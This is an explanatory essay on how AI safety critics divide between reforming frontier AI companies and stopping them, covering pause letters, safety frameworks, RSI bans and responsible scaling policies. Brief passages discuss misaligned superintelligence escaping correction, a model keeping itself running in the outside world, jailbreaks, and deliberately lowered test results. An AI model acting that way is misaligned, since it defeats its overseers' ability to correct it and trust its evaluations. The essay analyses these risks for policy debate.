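# Reforming frontier AI companies or stopping them: two kinds of criticism within the AI safety community

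## Frontier AI companies, the safety community and its two kinds of criticism

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many of their sharpest critics belong to the AI safety community, the researchers, advocates, funders and company staff who treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a priority. These critics largely share the same fear but disagree about what the companies should do. Reformists press them to build more safely. Abolitionists, who include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research and advocacy group, and the campaigners of the pause movement, think that no company should be building frontier systems under present conditions.

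### What the companies build, and what their founders fear

A frontier model starts as a very large neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable parameters. The company runs text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for following instructions, solving problems and carrying out long tasks on a computer. Developers don't program the resulting abilities directly, and nobody can yet fully explain a model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters. Researchers in the field therefore regard alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, as an unsolved problem.

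The most serious worry is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursued goals its makers did not intend, people might have no reliable way to correct it, and they might not get a second try. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their successors with little or no human involvement, could leave people less time to notice the mistake.

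Several founders of these companies held some version of this view before their companies were worth anything. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said that it might be best to pause as superintelligence came near and analyse the systems in minute detail. Press coverage of OpenAI's launch quoted co-founder Sam Altman as saying that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI over its direction and approach to safety, founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI executives, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*.

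Anthropic still describes the danger of the technology while building it. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, it acknowledged that letting AI systems design their next generation without supervision would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Mint reports that Anthropic also told investors in the listing documents about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model, Claude, helps to build the next. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September. Writing code under human direction is still some way short of RSI, but it is a step towards it.

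People who fear frontier AI usually justify building it by arguing that someone will build it anyway, so careful people should be in the lead. A leading lab could take time over safety that a lab further behind could not. This argument has drawn many worried people into the companies, and it explains much about the community that now criticises them.

### How one community came to hold both builders and critics

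Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces the safety community to two main sources. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and LessWrong, the online forum that grew up around his writing. The other is effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford philosophy that tries to use reason and evidence to work out how to do the most good, together with its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Justen adds that members of the community disagree vastly with one another, and its history supports this. In 2000, Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation that became MIRI, aiming to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The organisation began working on the alignment problem only later.

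In 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger close to both groups, compared AI safety to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmental activists. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace would do "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and an activist like Greta Thunberg might eventually go into the coal business. He wrote that AI safety really did work this way. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, then the two biggest companies advancing the technology. Safety advocates had helped to start the leading labs, and by Alexander's account most of an early $580 million for Anthropic came from rationalists (the LessWrong circle) and effective altruists who had been convinced by its safety pitch.

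Alexander himself pointed out that the comparison is unfair in one respect. People at the labs think that building AI and aligning it go together, much as aircraft makers also work on preventing crashes, whereas nobody at Exxon thinks that drilling is how one learns to stop climate change. He also argued against open hostility, because a campaign of shame would do most harm to the companies most capable of feeling shame, and firms that cared less would take the lead. He expected that safety advocates would also lose both their access to models and the goodwill of the AI researchers they hoped to recruit.

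Four years later the overlap remained, but relations were less friendly. The protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of its listing included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned as a researcher there two months earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that publicises AI risk, told reporters that some of the staff inside had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

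Newcomers often confuse this dispute with the one described in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), between people who study harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, and people who fear future systems that escape control. Nearly all the reformists and abolitionists discussed here belong to the second group. But the paper also warns that sorting opinions into two camps makes the people in between hard to see, and that applies to reformists and abolitionists too.

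### The pause letter of March 2023 and Yudkowsky's reply

The community's disagreement about the companies became public in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power behind new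 models. The letter quoted this statement and said that point had come.

The Future of Life Institute's follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), stressed that the letter asked for little and did not seek to ban AI research in general or the use of systems already on sale. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000.

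No frontier company paused, but it is hard to know how much to read into that. Alexander, summing up a debate on pausing that members of the community held later that year, reported that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway. A company could therefore have complied without changing its plans. He also reported that the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. They had signed it as a compromise, each in support of some other position.

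Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter. In an essay in *Time* magazine that same month, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it. The letter focused on AI that competes with people, while he worried about what happens once AI is smarter than people, a threshold that a lab might cross without noticing. He wrote that the most likely result of building such an AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take thirty years or more, and that if the first real attempt failed, nobody would be alive to learn from it.

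Because of that estimate, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not expect the companies to do any of this by themselves. He wrote that many researchers in the industry privately expected a catastrophe and kept working because others would go on if they quit, and he wanted the rest of humanity to solve that problem for them.

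The essay also marked a change of direction for MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical alignment work. Its strategy update for 2020 had not mentioned AI policy. By January 2024 its new chief executive was describing policy work as a "glimmer of hope".

### Safety frameworks

Companies that would not stop development instead published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A company names an ability that would worry it, for example giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and designs tests for it. It then lists the precautions it must have in place before it trains or releases a model that passes the threshold, such as stronger protection against theft of the model or filters against misuse. The company writes the framework, runs most of the tests and can revise the terms. Anthropic's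 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a conditional pause, a promise to stop development if adequate safeguards were missing, until the company removed it in February 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish similar documents. A framework is useful to critics who want to change a company's conduct because it gives them a standard in the company's own words. Critics who want the company to stop will notice that the company controls that standard.

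### Two stances, one company

Reformist critics ask a company to change how it develops AI and accept, at least for now, that it will keep developing it. Abolitionist critics hold that no company should be building frontier systems under present conditions. A criticism is reformist if a company that did everything the critic asked would still be training frontier models, and abolitionist if it would not.

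Anthropic faced both kinds of criticism within two days in November 2026. On the eve of its listing, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that suited it. According to Mint, CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. These complaints are reformist because Anthropic could address them by restoring its pledges and changing its lobbying while continuing to train Claude.

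The next day members of the group Stop AI blocked the entrance to Anthropic's offices, and police arrested around four of them. No revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy would satisfy a demand to stop AI.

Most of the criticism the company received that week fell somewhere between these two kinds. *The MisAnthropic Statement* makes no request about safety practice. That may be how it attracted such different signatories, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns online for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The hundred or so protesters who gathered before the blockade carried signs reading "Ban RSI", a demand that would forbid one way of building frontier systems and leave the companies free to use others. Africanews (2026) reported that one of their chants was "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", which, taken literally,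 is a request to build artificial superintelligence slowly. Coxon said at the same rally that the companies themselves were now the problem.

Few of these people would call themselves reformists or abolitionists, terms that come from older movements. Abolitionists campaigned to end slavery, and activists against prisons and against the use of animals later took up the name to set themselves apart from people who wanted better prisons or kinder farms. People in the AI safety community also use other terms. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* distinguishes those who would race to superintelligence safely from those who would not race. Buck Shlegeris, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, prefers "moderates" and "radicals". He describes radicals as advocating costly restrictions on AI development, and names MIRI and the pause campaigners as examples.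 Moderates, among whom he includes himself, look for relatively cheap precautions that companies might adopt.

Shlegeris, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, also warns against treating the two as tribes. Some of the difference comes from specialisation. He is excited about many radical projects and works as a moderate mostly because he is better at it. Organisations mix the stances as well, so the terms "reformist" and "abolitionist" describe demands better than the people making them. Seven months after the pause letter, FLI co-wrote a letter supporting AI licensing, a policy that assumes some developers will be allowed to operate. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public backed it.

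### What the disagreement is about

Arguments between the two stances tend to confuse three questions. The first is which stance is right, which depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is, whether alignment research can keep pace, and whether anyone could enforce a halt. The second is which stance moves companies. A critic who is right that Anthropic should not exist in its present form might still get more done by pressing it to guard its models better, or might find that small requests win small changes that the company later reverses. The third is which stance teaches its holders more. Shlegeris argues that moderates learn more from their work because company staff catch bad arguments, but he says explicitly that this is no strong reason to think moderates are right about strategy.

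Either stance can lose the community credibility and allies. Shlegeris concedes that people who work with the companies tend to become too friendly to them. Radicals risk alienating potential allies, and members of the community saw this as soon as Yudkowsky's essay appeared. On an effective altruist forum, one reader predicted that it would fail and that its failure would lose the community potential partners who cared about alignment and also hoped for good things from AI. Another reader had shown the essay to four friends outside the field, one of whom found it overwrought but still thought that safeguards made sense.

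## The range of demands between safer development and no development

One critic might want AI companies to file reports with the government, and another might want to forbid AI systems from doing AI research. Both critics count as reformists because Anthropic could keep training frontier models under either rule, although the reports would be a small burden for it and the ban a very large one. Abolitionists' demands vary just as much. Some want a treaty that would stop training for a few years, and others want governments to destroy models that people already use.

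These positions differ on what must stop, who must act, whether the stop depends on others stopping too, and what would end it. A slogan usually covers only one of these points, so two protesters carrying the same sign can want quite different things.

### What must stop, and who must act

Some critics ask for reporting and oversight but do not yet ask companies to stop anything. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warned in late 2026 about companies handing control of AI research to AI systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo called for reports showing the government how much of this research companies had already automated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* similarly aims to develop governance and oversight for models capable of recursive self-improvement.

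Other reformists want to turn voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. In 2026 US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the draft would turn the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law and make them easier to enforce. California's law, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In exchange, the industry would get a federal override of many state laws on AI, which it has long wanted.

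The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* wants states to agree on limits to what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. It doesn't endorse any specific limit, which helps it collect signatures but makes it hard to say what a company would have to give up.

Ban RSI, the group that called people to the November 2026 rally outside Anthropic, makes a much more specific demand. In *Their IPO. Our lives*, it writes that "The next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research." Companies already use AI to build AI, so the ban would let them keep using today's models for this research but not anything stronger. The group accepts that this would not slow the current rate of progress, only prevent it from rising. It would prefer a full, coordinated pause, and it calls the ban an easier first step and a bare minimum.

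Some critics with the same fear make a wider demand. According to Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, an organiser of the protest group Stop the AI Race, told reporters in March 2026 that his group wanted to pause AI because systems that can automate AI research could cause human extinction.

A prohibition on superintelligence would ban a result but still allow much of the work that might lead to it. FLI's 2025 call for such a prohibition drew support from across the political spectrum. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. The campaign group ControlAI wants countries to jointly prevent anyone from creating superintelligent AI. By September 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban it, with prison terms of 20 years for people who work on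 it, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

PauseAI and Stop AI would stop far more development. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands, has called since 2023 for an indefinite international pause on developing frontier systems, according to Longterm Wiki. Stop AI wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy existing ones and permanently ban their development. It considers any model at least as capable as GPT-4 to be general-purpose. By late 2026, that definition would cover the models behind every major chatbot.

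Critics of RSI disagree about who should act first. Raemon (2026) writes in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* that the protest's main request was for the government to ban RSI, for the labs to stop it voluntarily, or both. Ban RSI wants Anthropic to announce a plan to refrain from RSI, and then to urge other companies to follow or lobby for legislation. Coxon told reporters that Anthropic should lobby governments and coordinate with other companies to achieve a complete ban, IBTimes UK reported. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately and push for binding legislation that would make its competitors do the same.

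Elliot Callender, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, spend all its money lobbying for a bilateral treaty and warn its users directly about its product, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. All these people want Anthropic to act, but it could not deliver most of what they want by itself, because no company can pass a law or sign a treaty.

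### Pauses, halts and pacing

A pause stops the training of more capable models until stated conditions are met, while a halt has no set end. A pause whose conditions nobody can meet is in practice a halt, and campaigners often use the two words loosely.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if a stated danger sign appears, as in Anthropic's old framework, or if others stop too. In the community's 2023 debate on pausing, supporters of the danger-sign version argued that alignment researchers would learn more from the stronger models available later. They also expected more people to accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system than to accept an immediate ban on new systems. Yudkowsky's worry that a lab might cross the threshold without noticing applies here. Supporters answered that the trigger could be set cautiously enough to stop development well before the danger was certain.

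A pause that depends on others pausing has a different weakness, because everyone can promise it and still keep going. Shapira recounts in *Special Report* that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. Hassabis answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard. Anthropic combined both triggers when it urged labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

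In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier lab pause first and resume training if other companies do not follow. The lab would announce that it had ended all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and would move staff to alignment and product work. It would define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Irving was replying to Alexander's criticism of what Alexander calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that companies, staff and countries should stop whether or not others do.

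In a reciprocal pause, nobody has to stop first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, proposes that the US and China cooperate on a pause in frontier research. Semafor's *View* describes the pause as lasting a couple of years, and Kokotajlo told the outlet, "We're not exactly de-growthers." To make cheating difficult, chip factories, data centres and large chip buyers would register with their governments and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually, the chips would carry software that let either country halt their work at any time, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

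In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter of such a deal describes how it might start and stop. The two governments would build the means to enforce a pause in advance and agree on a red line that would trigger it. They would also agree on green lines, the methods of controlling AI that they would need to see before winding the pause down. With these lines agreed, they would not have to date the pause in advance. People could keep using existing models throughout.

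The campaign groups are less definite about when a pause should end. According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI's conditions are guaranteed safety and democratic control. Shapira, a member of its American sister organisation, PauseAI US, says in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* that the group wants the pause to last until it is safe to proceed. Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that a superintelligent system will stay safe forever, and concludes that nobody should ever build one. Campaigners who accept that premise in effect share Stop AI's conclusion if they insist on a guarantee, but not if they would accept strong evidence.

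Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Company leaders took up the term after Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Noahpinion quotes him as wanting to slow the improvement of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Because development continues under pacing, it never has to be restarted, and the debate is about how fast is too fast. Zvi reports that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who thinks people should retain control over AI, would need a cap on the rate of progress to make his own approach work but does not know a good way to set or implement one. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued for a "speed dial" rather than a pause button in Shapira's interview *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). She also wanted to prevent RSI without banning it.

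Some calls for a slower pace are only calls for the ability to slow down. Newsit's *Σάλος με παραίτηση ερευνητή από την Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers, including Coxon, signed a statement supporting international coordination so that governments could slow development if necessary. Someone could sign that statement and still think the current pace was fine.

### The demands in order

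The table runs roughly from the demand that would cost a frontier company least to the one that would end its business.

| Demand | Holder and date | What the holder wants | Does it depend on others stopping? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Apollo Research, late 2026 | Reports to government on how much AI research companies have automated | Nothing stops | No end set |
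| Binding safety frameworks | Trahan and Obernolte, 2026 draft | A federal, more enforceable version of the most ambitious state laws | Nothing stops in general | Repeal of the law |
| Conditional pause, on a danger sign | Anthropic, until February 2026 | The company stops if it lacks adequate safeguards | No | Adequate safeguards |
| Conditional pause, if others stop | Hassabis, January 2026 | A pause if every company and country pauses | Yes | Not stated |
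| Pacing | Amodei, September 2026 | Slower improvement in capabilities | He seeks coordination | Risk prevention keeping up |
| Ban on RSI | Ban RSI, November 2026 | No model stronger than today's works on its successor | No, someone must go first | Not stated |
| Reciprocal global pause | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The US and China pause frontier research together | Yes | The end of a temporary pause |
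| Indefinite global pause | PauseAI, since 2023 | An international pause on frontier development | It asks for a treaty | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
| Unilateral pause | Irving, November 2026 | One lab ends its frontier training runs | Not to begin, but it does to continue | Other companies failing to follow |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | FLI, October 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence | Not stated | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and public support |
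| Permanent ban | Stop AI, undated | Governments end general-purpose AI and destroy existing models | No | Nothing |

The order of these demands is only approximate. A unilateral pause could hurt a company more than a global pause of the same length, because its rivals would keep training. A prohibition on superintelligence would place no burden on companies at first if everyone agreed that superintelligence was still far away.

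### Tegmark's two camps

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) argues that people who identify with the community have increasingly split into two camps. Camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely", typically holds that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or competition from China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence", typically expects a race to end in extinction, tyranny or people losing their say over the future.

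There is some evidence that executives can agree about the danger of AI without supporting a prohibition. Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, alongside people who opposed racing. When FLI asked for support for a prohibition in 2025, Tegmark invited every chief executive of a US frontier company to sign, and none did.

Tegmark also thought that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until independent experts have approved them. He expected companies under such standards to keep making powerful AI tools that people could control. His Camp B therefore includes reformists, who would leave the companies in business, as well as abolitionists.

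Signatures are an imperfect guide to belief. Tegmark reported that an employee of one leading company would have signed but feared the professional consequences. An OpenAI employee replied that signing would do no harm at OpenAI, but declined to sign because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of work on it as distinct from work on AI in general. This employee also feared that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. Tegmark thinks lawyers and experts can settle the definitions once there is the political will for a ban. This approach is a reasonable way to start a campaign, but it leaves a company unsure whether its next model would be legal.

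Raemon, who later joined the protest at Anthropic, worried in the replies that naming two sides would harden them. The split also hid the difference between people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Others answered that both groups belong to Camp B and want the same things for now. One commenter wrote that PauseAI sees itself and Stop AI as currently on exactly the same team. This is persuasive for the near future, but less so for anyone deciding whether to help design a temporary pause.

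The more serious omission is people who would sign a treaty tomorrow but work with the companies in the meantime. One commenter proposed a third group for people who doubt that anyone can stop the race or align superintelligence during it, and who want both efforts to have enough resources. Another called this group "fake", arguing that almost everyone who claims the position actually supports racing. A third doubted that most of them were insincere. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence about how many there were.

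In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that his first choice is for everyone, governments included, to agree on a mutual pause. His second choice is for the companies that care most about alignment to work out a pause among themselves. He thinks the global pause, his Plan A, probably won't happen. According to Zvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander wants his fallback, Plan C, to be in good shape in that case, with safety-minded companies in the lead and using that lead to work on alignment. Zvi strongly disagrees with him about unilateral stops but grants that he clearly supports a global pause.

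Tegmark could place Alexander in Camp A because Alexander would rather see a careful company race than drop out alone, or just as easily in Camp B because he wants to end the race by agreement. The labels work better for the narrower question of whether a company is right to keep racing under present conditions.

A poll on an effective altruist forum suggests that many people hold intermediate views. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AI that matches people in all areas, and 26% wanted some form of pause now. Another 21% would pause at a particular event or threshold, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI development in a safe US lab. But 39 volunteers are a poor sample, and one critic pointed out that they did not include the movement's large donors or main institutions, which hold much of its power.

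### A company about to automate its own research

Suppose a company is about to train a model that it expects to do most of its research. Its current model writes nearly all its code, but people still choose the experiments and judge the results. The new model would do much of that work too.

Anthropic may be close to this point. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic told investors in its listing documents that it "may imminently meet" its framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The institute also cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that AI has nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. But doubling the speed of research is different from automating most of it, and the institute had reason to stress the figure because it was campaigning against the company.

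Apollo's proposal would let the training run go ahead, and the government would learn how much of the research the model had taken over. A law modeled on California's would probably let it go ahead too. The company would have to follow its published framework, but it could continue without violating that framework if it had not committed there to stopping at this point.

Anthropic's old conditional pause would have been stricter. But some tests of what a model can do require a trained model, so Anthropic might have found the danger sign only after it had a system that could do the company's research.

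Amodei's pacing would delay the training run or spread the improvement over a longer period, ideally with rivals slowing as well. The conditional pause Hassabis favours would take effect only once every other company and country was ready to join.

Taken literally, Ban RSI's demand would let the company train the new model and sell it to hospitals, banks and software firms. But the company could not use the model to build the next one, and no customer could use it to build a stronger AI. An inspector would have to know how people used the model inside the company, which is harder to see from outside than a large training run. Aguirre and Callender would want the company to immediately abandon its plan to automate research, then campaign for a law or treaty that held its rivals to the same rule.

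Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would know about the run in advance and could halt it. Plan A depends on what governments do, so it includes no instructions for the company if there is no such agreement. Alexander would have the company seek a pause with the rivals that care most about alignment and, failing that, try to keep its lead and use it for safety work. Irving would have it cancel the run and move its researchers to other work, then resume if nobody followed. Supporters of SURA would have it cancel the run regardless of what rivals did.

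A prohibition on superintelligence is the least clear about whether the new model would be allowed. The prohibition would cover the model if it far exceeded people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the model only matched good AI researchers, the company could claim it was allowed, even though such a model might go on to build superintelligence. That gap may help explain why Tegmark and Aguirre, who wanted the prohibition in 2025, pressed Anthropic specifically about RSI a year later.

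PauseAI would forbid the training run until its conditions were met everywhere. Stop AI would forbid it permanently and would want the company's current model destroyed, because it is already more capable than GPT-4.

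## The case for criticism that seeks to reform the companies

Most reformist arguments start from the prediction that the company in that example would train its new model whatever its critics said. Reformists then argue that careful conduct lowers the risk, that critics can get companies to act more carefully by asking for specific things, and that governments can eventually require every company to do what a few already do. They worked out these claims in detail in 2023, while arguing about safety frameworks, then known as responsible scaling policies.

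### If nobody stops

Many people who defended scaling policies did not think AI was safe. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated a 10% to 90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI if companies developed very advanced AI soon on roughly the current path. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a legally enforced global pause covering chips and algorithms as well as large training runs, possibly for decades.

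But he knew that most people did not share his views. Some thought the dangers far-fetched, some expected safety work to keep up, and some cared more about keeping the US ahead. He doubted that anyone could unite these people behind an immediate pause, but thought they could all accept a promise to stop under certain conditions. He also disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic and that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

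Karnofsky was particularly worried about a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that left chips and algorithms free to improve. When the ban ended, AI might advance much faster than otherwise. Still, he thought a US law against training anything beyond the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no international deal. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably reverse. He was objecting to the kinds of pause he feared campaigners would get, and he was unsure whether even those would be bad.

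Critics reply that the chances of a pause depend partly on what influential people say about it. One reader of *We're Not Ready* pointed to surveys in which the public supported a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would last once the pause damaged the chip industry.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its conditional pause. Karnofsky, who had joined the company the year before, led the change and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wrote that companies have a duty to create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky told critics there that the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against campaigns to pause now than against scaling policies. Another critic, who had long favoured limits on training runs, said he had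 never expected much support by this date. Neither side can show what would have happened if the companies had campaigned for a pause.

### Risk as a matter of degree

If development continues, the reformist case depends on partial measures being useful. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who helped to refine the idea of scaling policies, guessed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, which would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into a 1% chance. He expected strong signs of dangerous abilities to appear before any catastrophe, giving a developer time to add protections or stop. He granted that people could reasonably object to calling a 1% risk of extinction "responsible", and that a pessimist might expect a risk of more than 10% to remain even if every developer had a very good policy.

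Some abolitionists think partial measures achieve almost nothing, because they picture the chance of a good outcome as an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at the bottom, so a company far short of adequate safety gains little by becoming slightly safer. Karnofsky rejects this picture. He wants the most risk reduction possible "per unit of business pain", partly because he thinks burdensome rules with small benefits end up harming safety. In his view, they take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, tempt everyone else to satisfy only the letter of the rule, and make people resent safety work in general.

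Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic. The company's policy committed it to making its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) when users sought help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of this commitment. Other staff then had to run the filters cheaply on live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have managed this without something like the policy, because too many busy people had to cooperate. He has a personal stake in the matter, but he says he is quite uncertain whether the result was worth so much effort.

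Simeon Campos, who had been studying safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, thought the policies could not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. In standard risk management, as he described it in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), an organisation first decides how much harm it will tolerate and how likely that harm may be. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and reduces it to within those limits. The companies had skipped to testing for particular abilities. Anthropic wrote, for example, that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to be able to keep itself running in the outside world. Campos asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Without a number, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had been careless or unlucky.

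US regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Campos reported estimates above 1%, and as high as 5%, for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. These came from an informal poll of forecasters and safety researchers he knew, so they deserve little weight. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 protections since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't refute the estimates, because even at 5% a year, a catastrophe would most likely not have happened yet.

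Campos's criticism also applies to Christiano's tenfold reduction, since nobody had measured the risk before or after. But the remedies Campos proposed were reforms. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments", say publicly that they could not show the measures were enough, and point governments to stricter rules that would be enough. He also proposed that an independent body select a panel to estimate the risks of an ASL-3 system and publish its method.

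### Requests a company can grant

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that calls for a pause gave companies and governments nothing definite to do. Anyone who wants a pause rather than a halt presumably has some idea of what should end it. Hubinger suggested asking companies to put that condition in their policies and agree not to scale up until they met it. He thought that even people who wanted a full stop would do best to ask for thresholds that were nearly impossible to meet.

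He wanted companies to test models after fine-tuning, extra training that can bring out abilities a model doesn't normally show. He also wanted evidence, such as an outside audit, that nobody was deliberately lowering the results. He thought researchers could already reliably test what a model was able to do but not what it would try to do, so companies should leave an explicit blank in their policies for the second kind of test until someone invented it.

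Outsiders can check requests like these more easily than a promise to be careful. Christiano hoped that published policies would give the public something definite to debate and lead to pressure on companies to improve. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended that companies define risk thresholds that others could verify.

One critic commented on *RSPs are pauses done right* that specific requests would draw attention to whatever researchers could already measure. The critic said people would fill Hubinger's blank with something that looked like understanding, because that was easier than admitting ignorance.

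Campos also objected to an escape clause suggested by METR, which had developed the idea of scaling policies with Karnofsky. The clause would let a company continue if its rivals' work was dangerous enough and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Campos called this a "white knight clause" and said every company would see itself as the good one. An outsider could confirm that a company had tested its model and still not know whether a bad result would make the company stop.

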